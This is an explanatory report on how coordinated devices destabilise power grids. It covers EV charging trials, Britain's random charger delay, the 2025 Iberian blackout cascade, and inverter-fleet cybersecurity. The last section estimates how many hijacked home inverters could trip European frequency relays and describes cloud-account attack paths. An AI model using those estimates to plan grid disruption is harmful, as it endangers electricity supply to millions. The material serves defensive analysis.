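### Peaks in field trials

Field evidence supports the concern about fixed cheap periods. Besides the Alberta experiment described below, Hirth's review covers five studies that used real charging or meter data:

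| Place | Price signal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, a residential substation and industrial sites | Hourly price and a network charge that varies by time of day | 76% of overloads fell in the cheap night hours, with load up to 50% above the transformer's rating |
| Netherlands, 600 households | Extra charge for drawing over 5 kW between 5 p.m. and 2 a.m. | Charging moved to after 2 a.m., and the new overloads outweighed the relief |
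| Flanders, 42,089 smart meters | Day and night rates | Local lines with many high-power chargers peaked between 10 p.m. and 1 a.m. in winter |
| United Kingdom, 96 households | Lowest price from 11:30 p.m. to 5:30 a.m. | On simulated networks, the night peak reached 2.4 to 4 times the evening peak |
| Utrecht, public chargers | Day-ahead price and a charge based on transformer loading | Congestion fell from 1.6% to 1.3% of the time |

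The British result comes from Samende et al. (2025), *Herding from uncoordinated smart charging of EVs*. The charging data were real, but the multiples describe a future in which many more homes have electric cars. Utrecht was the only one of the five places without a new peak, and its scheme limited how much charging could happen at the low price.

The most informative trial is one that Bailey and colleagues ran in Alberta in 2023, because it assigned cars to groups at random. They recruited 202 electric cars and put 62 in a control group. The owners of another 70 earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kWh for charging at home in off-peak hours, a discount of about 19%. The owners of the last 70 earned the same reward for all home charging but let an app choose the times, which is known as managed charging. Few real transformers serve ten electric cars yet, so the researchers assigned the cars in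 groups of ten to hypothetical transformers of 12 to 24 kW and added typical household demand.

Under time-of-use pricing, overloads fell by 70% in peak hours and rose by 133% in off-peak hours. Since each period covers 12 hours, these changes imply that the total overload rose by only about 10%, but the average maximum demand on a ten-car transformer was 24% higher than in the control group. With managed charging, it was 17% lower than in the control group, because the app charged the cars on each transformer in sequence. Managed charging also reduced peak-hour overloads by 66%, with no increase at night.

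Owners overrode the app in 44 of 5,743 charging sessions, or under 1%. That is far below the rate for Ontario's thermostat events, probably because people don't notice a delayed charge while asleep and because owners who overrode the app lost that day's reward. Dropouts were a bigger problem. Twenty managed cars left the experiment, compared with nine in the time-of-use group. Nine of the twenty were Teslas that lost their connection after Tesla's systems blocked the app's frequent requests, and their owners never reconnected them.

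A study by the consultancy Brattle Group for EnergyHub, using data from car owners in Washington state, found savings of up to $400 per car each year from managed charging, with every car full by morning, KVIA reports. The Alberta trial is better evidence because EnergyHub sells managed charging.

### Recovery after a thermostat event

Air conditioners normally switch on and off at different moments, so only some of them run at once. When a demand-response event raises thermostat settings, most units stay off, and when the settings return to normal, they all have warm houses to cool at the same time. *Multi-scale Transactive Control In Interconnected Bulk Power Systems* identifies variety in devices' states as a key influence on how demand responds.

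Across all 320,000 homes in Ontario's thermostat program, the rebound that Huston and colleagues measured would add about 54 MW in the hour after an event. Pre-cooling would add about 176 MW in the hour before, nearly as much as the 189 MW the event saved. The pre-cooling is harmless if the grid has spare capacity at 3 p.m., but an operator who misjudges when the shortage will begin could make it worse.

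Hourly averages can hide a sharper jump in demand in the first few minutes of recovery. An aggregator can reduce this jump by returning homes to their normal settings in groups, much as a managed-charging app staggers car charging.

### Britain's random delay

Britain requires staggering by law. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require a charger to wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds, chosen to the nearest second, whenever charging would start or its rate would change. The charger must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be changed remotely. The owner can cancel the delay, and it doesn't apply if the charger has already had an equivalent random delay or is providing "response DSR services", meaning fast demand response for the grid.

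The UK Government planned the rule for home and workplace chargers below 50 kW. In its response to a 2019 consultation, it said the delay would help when power returns after an outage, as well as at the start of a cheap period. It may extend the default beyond ten minutes as the number of electric cars grows.

For grid frequency, the arithmetic strongly supports the rule. With a million chargers, about 1,667 would start each second. That number would vary by chance by roughly 40, or 0.3 MW, so demand would rise almost perfectly smoothly.

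The delay does very little to reduce the peak load on a local transformer. A car that charges for three hours and starts up to ten minutes late still overlaps with its neighbours for almost the whole time, so the ten cars on the street would still draw 70 kW by 9:10 p.m. Reducing that peak would require delays of hours, or an app that coordinates the cars.

The evidence that random starts work comes from simulations, and none of the six field studies in Hirth's review tested them. In an American simulation by Jones and colleagues, cars that all charged as soon as the cheap period began raised the peak on a residential line by 20%, and random starts lowered it by 5%. Starts spread over only ten minutes could hardly have had that effect. In a German simulation by Hein and colleagues, cars and heat pumps that followed the price loaded a transformer to 253% of its rating. Random charging starts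 reduced this to 112%, still an overload. The UK Government says smart meters already use random delays successfully, but its response gives no measurements.

The average delay is five minutes, which rarely matters to users overnight. But the delay also applies to stopping, so it can cost the owner money if a car is still charging when the cheap period ends. Ten extra minutes at 7 kW uses about 1.2 kWh. If the day rate is 20p per kWh higher, the owner pays at most about 23p more, and nothing extra if the car is already full by then.

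Fast grid services would suffer much more without the exemption. Centrica, a British energy supplier, objected during the consultation that a ten-minute delay would disrupt cars taking part in demand response. The events of August 2019 support its objection, because frequency reached its lowest point 76 seconds after the lightning strike, when only about one in eight randomly delayed chargers would have stopped. But the exemption removes the protection from the fleets that react fastest. Akoury and Scheper say that the delay also doesn't apply when an aggregator follows prices that change during the day, so many companies acting on the same late forecast could still move their cars within seconds. A single company's command to a whole fleet raises a similar risk, as do devices with the same disconnection threshold.

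Random delay can also prolong errors in the control room's data. If meter readings are five seconds old on average, a million chargers starting over 30 seconds would briefly put NESO's data off by about 1,200 MW. If they start over ten minutes, the error is about 58 MW but lasts the whole ten minutes. Both cases exceed what NESO can tolerate, which is 300 MW for 5 seconds or 50 MW for 30 seconds. In the 2035 scenario with the most devices, Akoury and Scheper counted 7,960 breaches a year with random delay and 4,680 without it, but the delay made large errors rarer and much smaller. That is a reasonable trade because a large, sudden error is more dangerous than a small, steady one.

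The Energy Networks Association, which represents the companies that run Britain's networks, doubts that random delay will be enough once many more people charge at home. It also warns that several customers could override the delay at the same time. NESO says people might, for example, rush to charge after an official warning of tight supplies or a forecast of severe weather, or override smart controls after a power cut, when the grid has the least capacity to spare.

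## How can equipment that follows its settings cause a blackout?

A protection setting can make thousands of devices act together, just as an hour of low electricity prices can. Relays and inverters disconnect when voltage or frequency passes a limit, because staying connected could damage equipment. If many of them have the same limit, they all disconnect from the grid at once.

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power this way on 28 April 2025. More than 50 million people had no electricity, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, investigated the blackout and published a 472-page final report in March 2026. The panel's summary, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), calls it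 the first European blackout of its kind, with excessive voltage as the driving force.

The panel found many interacting causes, none of which was an AI system. The devices involved were mostly relays, inverters and generator controls with fixed rules. An earlier Spanish government inquiry ruled out a cyberattack, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*.

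### The half hour before the collapse

Solar and wind output was normal for the season that morning, and Spain was exporting about 5 GW. Then the grid began to oscillate, with power and voltage swinging rhythmically. In the first episode, from 12:03 to 12:08, they swung 0.63 times per second, and the panel traced the oscillation to inverter-type equipment in southern Spain. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, large areas of the European grid swung against each other about once every five seconds.

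Spanish and French operators calmed both episodes by cutting exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain. These steps left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. It was still below 420,000 volts (420 kV) on the main 400 kV network at 12:32, when it began to climb again. Power Magazine gives the rest of the sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises at many points, and large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
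| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW of solar generation |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar disconnects across several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and emergency schemes disconnect demand |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open |
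| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

The three large disconnections happened over about 21 seconds and totaled 2,010 MW. Including other losses, the grid had lost more than 2.5 GW of generation by 12:33:18, about a tenth of Spain's demand. Britain's grid recovered within minutes from its losses in August 2019, but in Spain each disconnection worsened the condition that had triggered it.

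### Why voltage kept rising

A long high-voltage line both produces and consumes reactive power. In simplified units, its net production is

$$Q_{\text{line}} = BV^2 - XI^2$$

where $V$ is voltage, $I$ is current, and $B$ and $X$ are fixed properties of the line. A heavily loaded line consumes more than it produces. A lightly loaded one has a surplus, which pushes voltage up unless something absorbs it, and the surplus grows as voltage rises. This is why calming the oscillations had a side effect.

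Power stations can absorb the surplus, but most Spanish renewable plants did so at a fixed power factor, which means in constant proportion to the real power they produced. The two possible rules for the reactive power $Q$ that a plant absorbs are

$$Q = kP \quad \text{(fixed power factor)}, \qquad Q = K(V - V_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{(voltage control)}$$

where $P$ is the plant's output, $V_{\text{ref}}$ is the target voltage, and $k$ and $K$ are settings. Only the second rule contains the voltage. With a power factor of 0.98, for example, a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for every unit of output. A group of plants producing 500 MW absorbs about 100 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power), whether the voltage is dangerously high or low. If a change in market schedules cuts their output to zero, they stop absorbing anything.

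When large renewable plants reduced output at 12:32, they also absorbed less reactive power, and voltage rose. When a relay then disconnected a plant, the plant stopped absorbing reactive power altogether. The lost output also left some lines more lightly loaded, which added to the reactive power surplus.

The plants were following Spanish rules. EPRI (2025) noted that Spain had for years required renewable plants to be capable of voltage control, but that nobody used the capability. American inverters also have capabilities that their default settings leave unused.

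Conventional power stations did have to help control voltage, but several large ones absorbed the required amount of reactive power less than 75% of the time. The rules didn't specify how quickly they had to respond or set a financial penalty for falling short. Some appeared to be running on the manufacturer's default settings.

Operators also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but staff in Spain switch these by hand. Only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, partly because operators had disconnected some during the low-voltage swings a few minutes earlier and had no time to reconnect them.

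### When one disconnection leads to the next

Whether such a chain dies out depends on how many plants have nearly the same threshold. Suppose each megawatt lost raises the voltage by $a$ kilovolts, and $n$ megawatts of generation have thresholds within each kilovolt above the present level. The first loss, $P_0$, then trips $na$ times as much generation, which trips more in turn. If $na$ is below 1, the total loss settles at

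$$P_{\text{total}} = \frac{P_0}{1 - na}$$

Suppose losing 100 MW raises voltage by 0.5 kV. If plants totaling 100 MW have their thresholds within each kilovolt, $na$ is 0.5, and an initial loss of 400 MW grows to 800 MW and stops. If the total is 250 MW per kilovolt, $na$ is 1.25, and plants keep disconnecting until none are left. These numbers are invented, and a real grid is much less uniform. But an engineer can't judge a setting by looking at one plant, because the individual thresholds could be equally reasonable in both cases.

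### Trips within the rules and trips that came too early

Most of continental Europe keeps its 400 kV networks between 380 and 420 kV. Spain allowed up to 435 kV at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The operator could therefore legally run the network at a voltage where some plants were allowed to disconnect, so the safety margin could disappear without anyone making a mistake.

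Other plants disconnected too early. Some had thresholds below the legal limit, and some tripped without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass. In other cases, the relay measured voltage away from the point where the plant joins the grid, according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026).

It matters where a relay measures voltage, because a transformer passes voltage changes on one side to the other in proportion to its ratio. A transformer set to turn 400 kV into 235 kV would deliver about 247 kV if the main network rose to 420 kV, until its ratio could be adjusted. A relay on the lower side might then measure a dangerous voltage while the main network was still within its normal range. Modern Power Systems reported that the Granada transformer tripped on its 220 kV side. Earlier that day, at about 11:05, transformers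 supplying the railway had also tripped at two substations near Zaragoza while the main network was within range. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish system operator, inferred that the owner of those transformers had not adjusted them quickly enough.

Several renewable plants may also share one substation that collects their output, so a single relay can disconnect them all. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) found that overvoltage protection disconnected such substations during the cascade.

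Red Eléctrica (2026) counts at least nine incorrect disconnections and points out that the N-1 standard covers only one failure. But that standard is based on the assumption that failures are mostly independent. When nine plants respond to the same rise in voltage, their disconnections are closer to one failure than to nine separate ones.

### Rooftop solar and missing records

Before the Granada transformer disconnected, about 208 MW of small wind and solar plants had quickly reduced output or disconnected for unknown reasons. Net demand on local networks had also risen by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels stopped supplying the homes beneath them. If rooftop systems of 4 kW had caused the entire increase, about 79,000 would have had to disconnect. The true number was probably lower, because higher voltage also makes some appliances draw more power.

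Data from two inverter manufacturers showed that small solar systems tripped as voltage on the main network rose. Their protection responds to street-level voltage, which can be too high even when the main network is within limits. The delay before the inverters reconnected also mattered. Households would have had little reason to notice this before the power failed, and the distribution company could not have seen it directly because it had no live production data for generators below 1 MW.

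The panel could not investigate rooftop solar in depth, so the evidence shows that these systems contributed to the blackout, but not how much. It is still unknown whether better settings on rooftop systems alone would have prevented it.

Records from larger plants were incomplete too. Several owners told the panel that they had no fault recordings, which left investigators unable to explain some of the early trips. Many clocks were also too poorly synchronised to put events within the same second in order, according to passages quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026). The order matters in a cascade because a plant that disconnected a fifth of a second before its neighbour may have caused the neighbour to disconnect. The final group of trips may also have been larger than the recorded 928 MW, since Modern Power Systems reports that the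 fall in frequency suggested more than 1,100 MW.

### Why the emergency schemes failed

Spain and Portugal had relays that disconnect customers when frequency falls, like the ones that stopped the decline in Britain in 2019. They worked as designed, but disconnecting customers addresses a shortage of power, and Spain's first problem was excess voltage. EPRI warns that disconnecting demand sometimes makes overvoltage worse, because lines then carry less current and absorb less reactive power ($XI^2$). Disconnecting customers can also cut off solar panels on the same local lines when the grid needs their output.

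More inertia would not have prevented the blackout either. When the panel simulated a grid with more rotating mass, Spain and Portugal still fell out of step with the rest of Europe. The cascade did not happen in simulations with more capacity to absorb reactive power.

### The dispute over responsibility

Red Eléctrica said the panel's report vindicated it and that it "did not fail". It stresses that the panel did not list the company's schedule of power stations among the causes, and that the blackout would not have happened if conventional plants had absorbed more reactive power. The electricity companies reply that earlier warnings had alerted Red Eléctrica to the voltage problems, according to Nació Digital's *La CNMC obre 20 expedients sancionadors a diverses empreses*.

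EPRI's review also supports the companies, though two of them, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for it. It found that fewer plants capable of controlling voltage were scheduled on 28 April than on any other day it examined in 2025. One such plant had become unavailable the night before and had no replacement.

The two accounts are more compatible than they seem from the argument. If each plant absorbs less than it should, a grid needs more plants, and Spain had few running. Red Eléctrica's simulation shows that better performance by the existing plants would have been enough, but it doesn't rule out that extra plants would also have helped.

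The panel did not assign liability. Spain's energy and competition regulator, the CNMC, opened 20 cases in April 2026, as Libertad Digital's *La CNMC abre expediente a Red Electrica por infracción "muy grave"* (2026) reported. One concerned a possible "very serious" infringement by Red Eléctrica connected with the day's schedule, and the other 19 concerned possible "serious" infringements at power stations. The CNMC said that opening the cases did not mean it blamed those companies for the blackout.

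By October the total had grown to about fifty cases due to close in March 2027, with Red Eléctrica's left until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). The first fines were proposed in December for minor infringements, with a maximum of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) lists three "very serious" cases, including those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company.

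The blackout also fed an argument about Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close nuclear plants (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026). ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewable energy, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). Wind and solar plants played a large part in the cascade because of their control rules and settings, which owners and regulators can change without closing the plants.

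### Germany's 50.2 Hz rule

In the 2000s, Germany required small solar inverters to disconnect immediately if grid frequency rose to 50.2 Hz. This was harmless when there were few of them. But by the end of 2011, Germany had about 25 GW of solar panels, many with this setting, while the whole continental European grid held automatic reserves for a sudden loss of 3 GW. On a sunny day, a modest rise in frequency could have disconnected far more generation than the reserves could replace. Germany discovered the problem before it caused a blackout.

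Unlike the Spanish trips, these would have moved the grid in the right direction, because losing generation lowers a high frequency. But they would have cut so much generation that frequency could have fallen far enough for relays to start disconnecting customers.

Germany's System Stability Ordinance of 2012 required network companies to have the settings changed at existing installations, mainly those above 10 kW. Rules for newer inverters replaced the sudden disconnection with a gradual reduction:

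$$P = P_0\,[1 - 0.4\,(f - 50.2)]$$

where $P_0$ is the output when frequency passes 50.2 Hz. At 50.7 Hz, an inverter supplies 80% of that output instead of nothing. Inverters that could not reduce output gradually could have different thresholds. If 10 GW of them were divided equally among 13 steps of 0.1 Hz, each step would remove about 770 MW, well within the 3,000 MW reserve.

### Virginia's data centres

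Large consumers can also disconnect together. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia briefly lowered the voltage, and about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand switched to backup power. Relays cleared the fault normally. The grid's operators had not expected the data centres to disconnect, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* and a summary of it by NS Energy.

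Switching to backup batteries and generators was reasonable for each data centre, because a voltage dip can crash its computers. But the sites had similar control rules, which Bauer (2025), in slides for NERC, calls "3 strikes you're out". After repeated disturbances in a short time, the backup system stops returning the site to the grid automatically, and staff have to reconnect it by hand. Data Center Dynamics reports that 60 sites switched and that their demand did not return to the grid for hours.

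Frequency and voltage rose when the demand disappeared. Voltage did not reach a dangerous level, but operators had to bring it back to its normal range. Planners had traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations, and much less for a sudden loss of demand on this scale.

A similar event followed in February 2025. PJM, the region's system operator, estimates the loss at about 1,500 MW, while NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. The largest event so far came on 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 MW of data-centre load switched to backup power after another line fault, according to *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a report to PJM's operating committee. PJM restored its balance within nine minutes, against a limit of 30. In an account published by PJM, the committee's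 chair, Emanuel Bernabeu, complained that the data centres were "disconnecting too early". The 2026 loss was about two and a half times the loss two years earlier, so the successful recovery gives only limited reassurance about the next event.

### Ride-through and staggered settings

A ride-through rule tells equipment how long it must stay connected at each abnormal voltage or frequency. It might have to tolerate a small rise indefinitely, a larger one for a second and an extreme one for only a few milliseconds. The protection setting then has to fit between what the grid can normally produce and what would damage the equipment:

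$$V_{\text{operating}} < V_{\text{trip}} < V_{\text{damage}}$$

In Spain, the first gap was 0 to 5 kV for equipment that met the rules exactly. Applying the usual European ceiling of 420 kV would widen it to 15 to 20 kV without changing any relays.

The panel recommends this change, checks on protection thresholds and delays, and a requirement for small solar systems to ride through high voltage. It also recommends automatic shunt reactors, voltage control instead of fixed power factor, and an investigation whenever a generator trips unexpectedly on an ordinary day. These investigations are cheap and could find a faulty setting years before it contributes to a blackout. Spain's new rule allowing renewable plants to control voltage took full effect on 17 March 2026, three days before the panel published its report.

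Press accounts give different totals for the recommendations. Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* (2026) gives 17, pv magazine 22 and PV Tech 23. Power Magazine lists 23, of which 13 address the root causes and 10 address wider weaknesses. Two of the 13 amend recommendations made after a 2024 incident in southeast Europe. All the recommendations are voluntary.

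An inverter set to ride through disturbances may also keep feeding a street that a storm has cut off from the grid, which could endanger repair crews. Engineers therefore need a separate way to detect when a street is cut off, so that they can safely relax the inverter's voltage and frequency limits.

Staggered settings work well where disconnecting pushes the grid back towards normal, as with Germany's inverters. They are weaker against a cascade like Spain's. Spreading the thresholds reduces $n$, the amount of generation that trips for each kilovolt the voltage rises, but a large enough first loss can still use up the reserve of stable plants. Those plants also have to absorb more reactive power as voltage rises, which reduces $a$. Staggering may also be unfair to the owners with the lowest thresholds, who lose output most often.

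All of these remedies require someone to review settings as the grid changes. Kritzinger (2026) argues in *Modern system, modern rules* that devices need settings for today's grid rather than the grid that existed when they were installed. Germany's retrofit needed work at hundreds of thousands of sites. Many newer inverters accept new settings over the internet, which makes corrections much faster but also means one bad update could give an entire fleet the same wrong threshold.

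## Who can switch a whole fleet of devices from a distance?

The channel that delivers new settings to thousands of inverters can often also switch them off. The device maker normally runs this channel, and aggregators, installers and owners have access to parts of it. An attacker can also gain access by stealing their passwords or finding a flaw in the maker's cloud service, the remote computers that collect the devices' data and send them commands.

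### From an account to an inverter

*SUN:DOWN* (2025), a study by the American security company Forescout, explains that a small communication module connects a solar inverter to the internet and sends its measurements to the maker's cloud. The owner's phone app generally works through the same cloud, so a command sent from inside the house may pass through a server in another country before it reaches the inverter. Large solar farms use a maker's cloud less often, because engineers run many of them from a utility's control centre.

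Batteries, chargers and thermostats have similar chains of control. An aggregator often adds a link by sending its commands to the maker's cloud, as in the Californian thermostat test. The household agreed to the aggregator's program, but the maker's access came with the device and usually continues if the household leaves the program.

The damage someone could do with an account depends on how many devices it covers and what it allows them to change. An owner's account usually covers one home, an installer's may cover hundreds, and some of the maker's staff can reach the whole fleet. Permission to install software is more powerful than permission to change settings, because new software can remove any limit that exists only in the old software.

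### How many homes equal a power station

If someone changes the power of $N$ devices at once, the grid sees a change of

$$\Delta P = N\,s\,\Delta p$$

where $s$ is the fraction of devices that respond and $\Delta p$ is the average change in each. Continental Europe's grid plans for a sudden loss of 3 GW. If 375,000 home inverters were each producing 8 kW and all switched off, the loss would be the same.

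Forescout cites an earlier calculation that losing 4.5 GW would take European frequency below 49 Hz, where relays start disconnecting customers. An attacker could cause that loss by switching off about 536,000 home inverters, which Forescout puts at less than 2% of Europe's solar capacity. These figures apply when panels are near full output, which happens only around midday in clear weather. At a quarter of full output, an attacker would need four times as many inverters, and at night the panels generate no power to cut off.

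Batteries work at night, and they can also switch from supplying power to drawing it. If Sunrun's battery fleet in California went from exporting 425 MW to charging at the same rate, grid operators would have to make up 850 MW.

The fleets of the large solar manufacturers are bigger still. According to SolarQuotes, more than 900,000 systems with a combined capacity of over 40 GW use the online portal of SMA, a German manufacturer. Three gigawatts is 7.5% of 40 GW. However, SMA's systems are spread across many separate grids in more than 200 countries and territories, so shutting them all down would take much less than 40 GW from any one grid.

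Experts told Reuters that control of 3 to 4 GW could cause widespread disruption in Europe, according to TechCentral, while Christoph Podewils of the European Solar Manufacturing Council put the threshold at about 10 GW in DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026). His members would gain from restrictions on Chinese rivals, but his figure is the least alarming one here. Any single threshold is misleading, because the location of the devices can matter as much as their number. Spain's grid collapsed because of voltage problems after losing little more than 2.5 GW.

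### Forty-six flaws in three makers' systems

Forescout (2025) examined products from six of the world's ten largest makers of solar inverters and found 46 new flaws in the products of three. It reported the flaws privately, and all three makers had fixed them by the time it announced the results on 27 March 2025.

| Maker | New flaws | Most serious possible result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMA | 1 | Running unauthorised code on its web portal | Fixed on 19 December 2024 |
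| Sungrow | 15 | Taking over inverters | Fixed, with detailed discussions about improving security |
| Growatt | 30 | Taking over accounts and inverters | Fixed by 13 March 2025, after several reminders |

Growatt took three and a half months from the first notice. According to SolarQuotes, another researcher had reported many similar flaws to the company a couple of years earlier and said he received no reply.

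The findings show that outsiders could have gained access, but causing a blackout would take much more. Forescout warns that flaws in a cloud portal don't automatically give full control of the inverters connected to it. It found no significant weaknesses at Huawei, Ginlong Solis or GoodWe, but it had limited time and lacked test accounts for some makers, so these three companies' products may be no safer than the others.

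### When home devices stopped working

In November 2024, some Deye inverters in the United States stopped working and displayed a message telling their owners to contact a dealer. *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, a BornCity blog post, dates the shutdown to 15 November and also mentions reports from Canada, Puerto Rico and Panama. Nobody has published a reliable count of the affected inverters.

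Deye, a Chinese inverter maker, denies that it switched anything off. It told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that "a few inverters", all in the United States, had displayed the message, and that it had not controlled them remotely. According to Deye, its inverters regularly check whether they are authorised, and a failed check triggers the message automatically. BornCity interprets a statement from Sol-Ark, an American company, to mean that Deye shut the inverters down over the internet.

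The background was at least partly commercial. Deye builds inverters for Sol-Ark, which reportedly has the exclusive right to sell them in the United States, but other companies had been importing Deye's own brand. Deye said the imported models lacked American safety certification. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions and offered affected households discounted replacements.

Whichever account is right, the maker's built-in mechanism stopped equipment that people had paid for. An owner in Costa Rica commented on the BornCity post that he had spent 16 days without power or water before Deye gave him a code. His story is unverified, but a house with no grid connection can easily depend on one inverter for everything.

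Devices can also stop working without a dispute. heise online's *Balcony power plants* reports that an automatic update left some small Deye systems unable to feed in electricity. The problem seemed to affect mainly owners who had not connected the external safety relay that Deye had supplied later to meet German rules. Some owners received the update even though they had tried to block it in their firewall.

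A cloud outage can disable many devices at once without anyone sending a command. When part of Amazon's cloud failed on 20 October 2025, some people could not use their Alexa speakers or Ring doorbells, although nothing in their homes had broken.

### Poland, 29 December 2025

During snowstorms and cold weather, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, two plants that produce both heat and electricity, and a manufacturing company. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer emergency teams, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

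At the farms, the attackers damaged the controllers that connect each site to its distribution company. The company could no longer monitor or control the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity, and the transmission operator saw no effect on the grid's stability. CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk. Even so, losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

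The attackers could damage so many farms in one day partly because the sites were alike. The farms used the same brand of firewall, and many of their devices still had factory passwords. CERT Polska adds that companies in the industry often reuse accounts and passwords across sites. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several parts fail together because they share a setting, signal, data source or supplier. The farms were vulnerable to this kind of failure even though the attackers had no central cloud to command them all from.

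The larger heat plant supplies almost half a million customers. Its security software blocked a program designed to destroy data, although signs of intruders in the plant's network went back to March.

The attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, became public only in August 2026. The attackers stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups while the attackers were still in the network, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The plant first blamed a contractor's engineers who were working there. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew about the other attacks.

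CERT Polska attributed the attacks to a group with links to Russia's security service, the FSB. The security firms ESET and Dragos named a different group with moderate confidence, according to The Hacker News (2026).

| Case | Access | What stopped | Loss of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 solar flaws | Researchers showed that it was possible | Nothing | None |
| Deye inverters | The maker had built in a check | An unknown number of inverters | One unverified report of 16 days |
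| Polish wind and solar farms | Attackers had it | Remote monitoring and control | None |
| Larger Polish heat plant | Attackers had it | No heat or power production | None |
| Smaller Polish heat plant | Attackers had it | A turbine and water treatment, briefly | None |

A similar case occurred in the United States in March 2019. According to Forescout, an attack repeatedly restarted a firewall for 12 hours, and a utility could no longer monitor 500 MW of wind and solar power, which kept generating.

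### Keeping a remote command from becoming a blackout

The Polish farms kept running because they could generate power without instructions from the distribution company. Home batteries also need to be able to run without outside instructions, by following a stored schedule as a thermostat does.

If every battery in a large fleet is set to stop as soon as it loses contact, an outage at the aggregator removes the whole fleet's output at once. Giving each command an expiry time would be safer, because a battery that lost contact would then finish the current command and move gradually to its stored schedule.

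**Limits on how fast a fleet can change.** Suppose a fleet producing $F$ can shut down only at a steady rate over a time $T$. The grid has an automatic reserve $R$, and other power stations can add $\rho$ megawatts each second. At the end of the shutdown the shortfall is $F - \rho T$, so the reserve can cover it if

$$T \geq \frac{F - R}{\rho}$$

With a fleet of 4,500 MW, a reserve of 3,000 MW and an illustrative $\rho$ of 5 MW per second, the shutdown has to take at least five minutes. A 10,000 MW fleet would need more than 23 minutes. The limit only gives operators more time, and they still have to find enough replacement power.

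The limit also has to be in a part of the device that remote commands and software updates can't change. Britain's random delay for car chargers doesn't meet this requirement, because someone who controlled the settings remotely might be able to shorten it. Slowing remote commands need not slow the response to a grid emergency, because an inverter can still react within a second to the grid frequency it measures itself.

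One company or account should not be able to command a fleet alone. In 2022, the company behind a solar monitoring platform had to explain an exposed account to DIVD, a Dutch group that reports security flaws. It said the account could upload software, but that operating an inverter also required authorisation from the inverter's maker (DIVD, 2022). DIVD's notice gives only the company's word for this, but the arrangement is sensible if the two approvals are truly separate.

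Hidden connections can undo the separation. Polish distribution companies require a simple serial link to each farm's controller, which makes it harder for an attacker at a farm to reach the company's own network. But the attackers reached the smaller heat plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that a distribution company managed for such sites. The network's settings let any device on it contact any other. CERT Polska found that such settings were common in Poland, and recommends isolating the devices from each other and trusting such a network no more than the internet.

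A device maker can use a secret key to add a digital signature to new software. The device checks the signature with a matching public key and refuses software that someone else has written or altered. Some of the damaged Polish controllers could do this, but nobody had switched the check on. The check might have failed even if it had been on, because it had a flaw that the maker fixed only in a later version.

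A maker's good intentions do not protect its devices from attackers. After the Deye shutdowns, EG4 Electronics and Luxpowertek (2024) promised never to use unauthorised code to disable customers' inverters. CISA's *EG4 Electronics EG4 Inverters (Update A)*, a US government security advisory, later warned that EG4's inverters could accept new software without checking its integrity, so an attacker might install malicious code.

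### Few suppliers and fast repairs

According to Forescout, Huawei and Sungrow together supplied 52% of the world's solar inverters in 2022. DW reports that Chinese makers have provided the inverters for more than 220 GW of European solar capacity, and that nobody is known to have used them to shut down part of a European grid. In 2025, Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. The report relied on two unnamed people, who would not name the makers or say how many devices the experts had found.

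In May 2026, the European Commission confirmed that money it manages directly could no longer pay for Chinese inverters. Existing ones may stay in use, and member states can still buy them with their own money.

Central control also makes repairs much faster. On 23 April 2025, DIVD told Sungrow about another flaw in its systems. Sungrow fixed it 44 days later, on 6 June, and DIVD (2025) told customers that they did not need to do anything. The central fix avoided the site-by-site work that Germany's 50.2 Hz retrofit required. Speed may matter more as AI helps attackers. pv magazine reports an estimate that breaking into APsystems inverters would have taken about three days without AI and one hour with it. APsystems expected the repair to take about three months.

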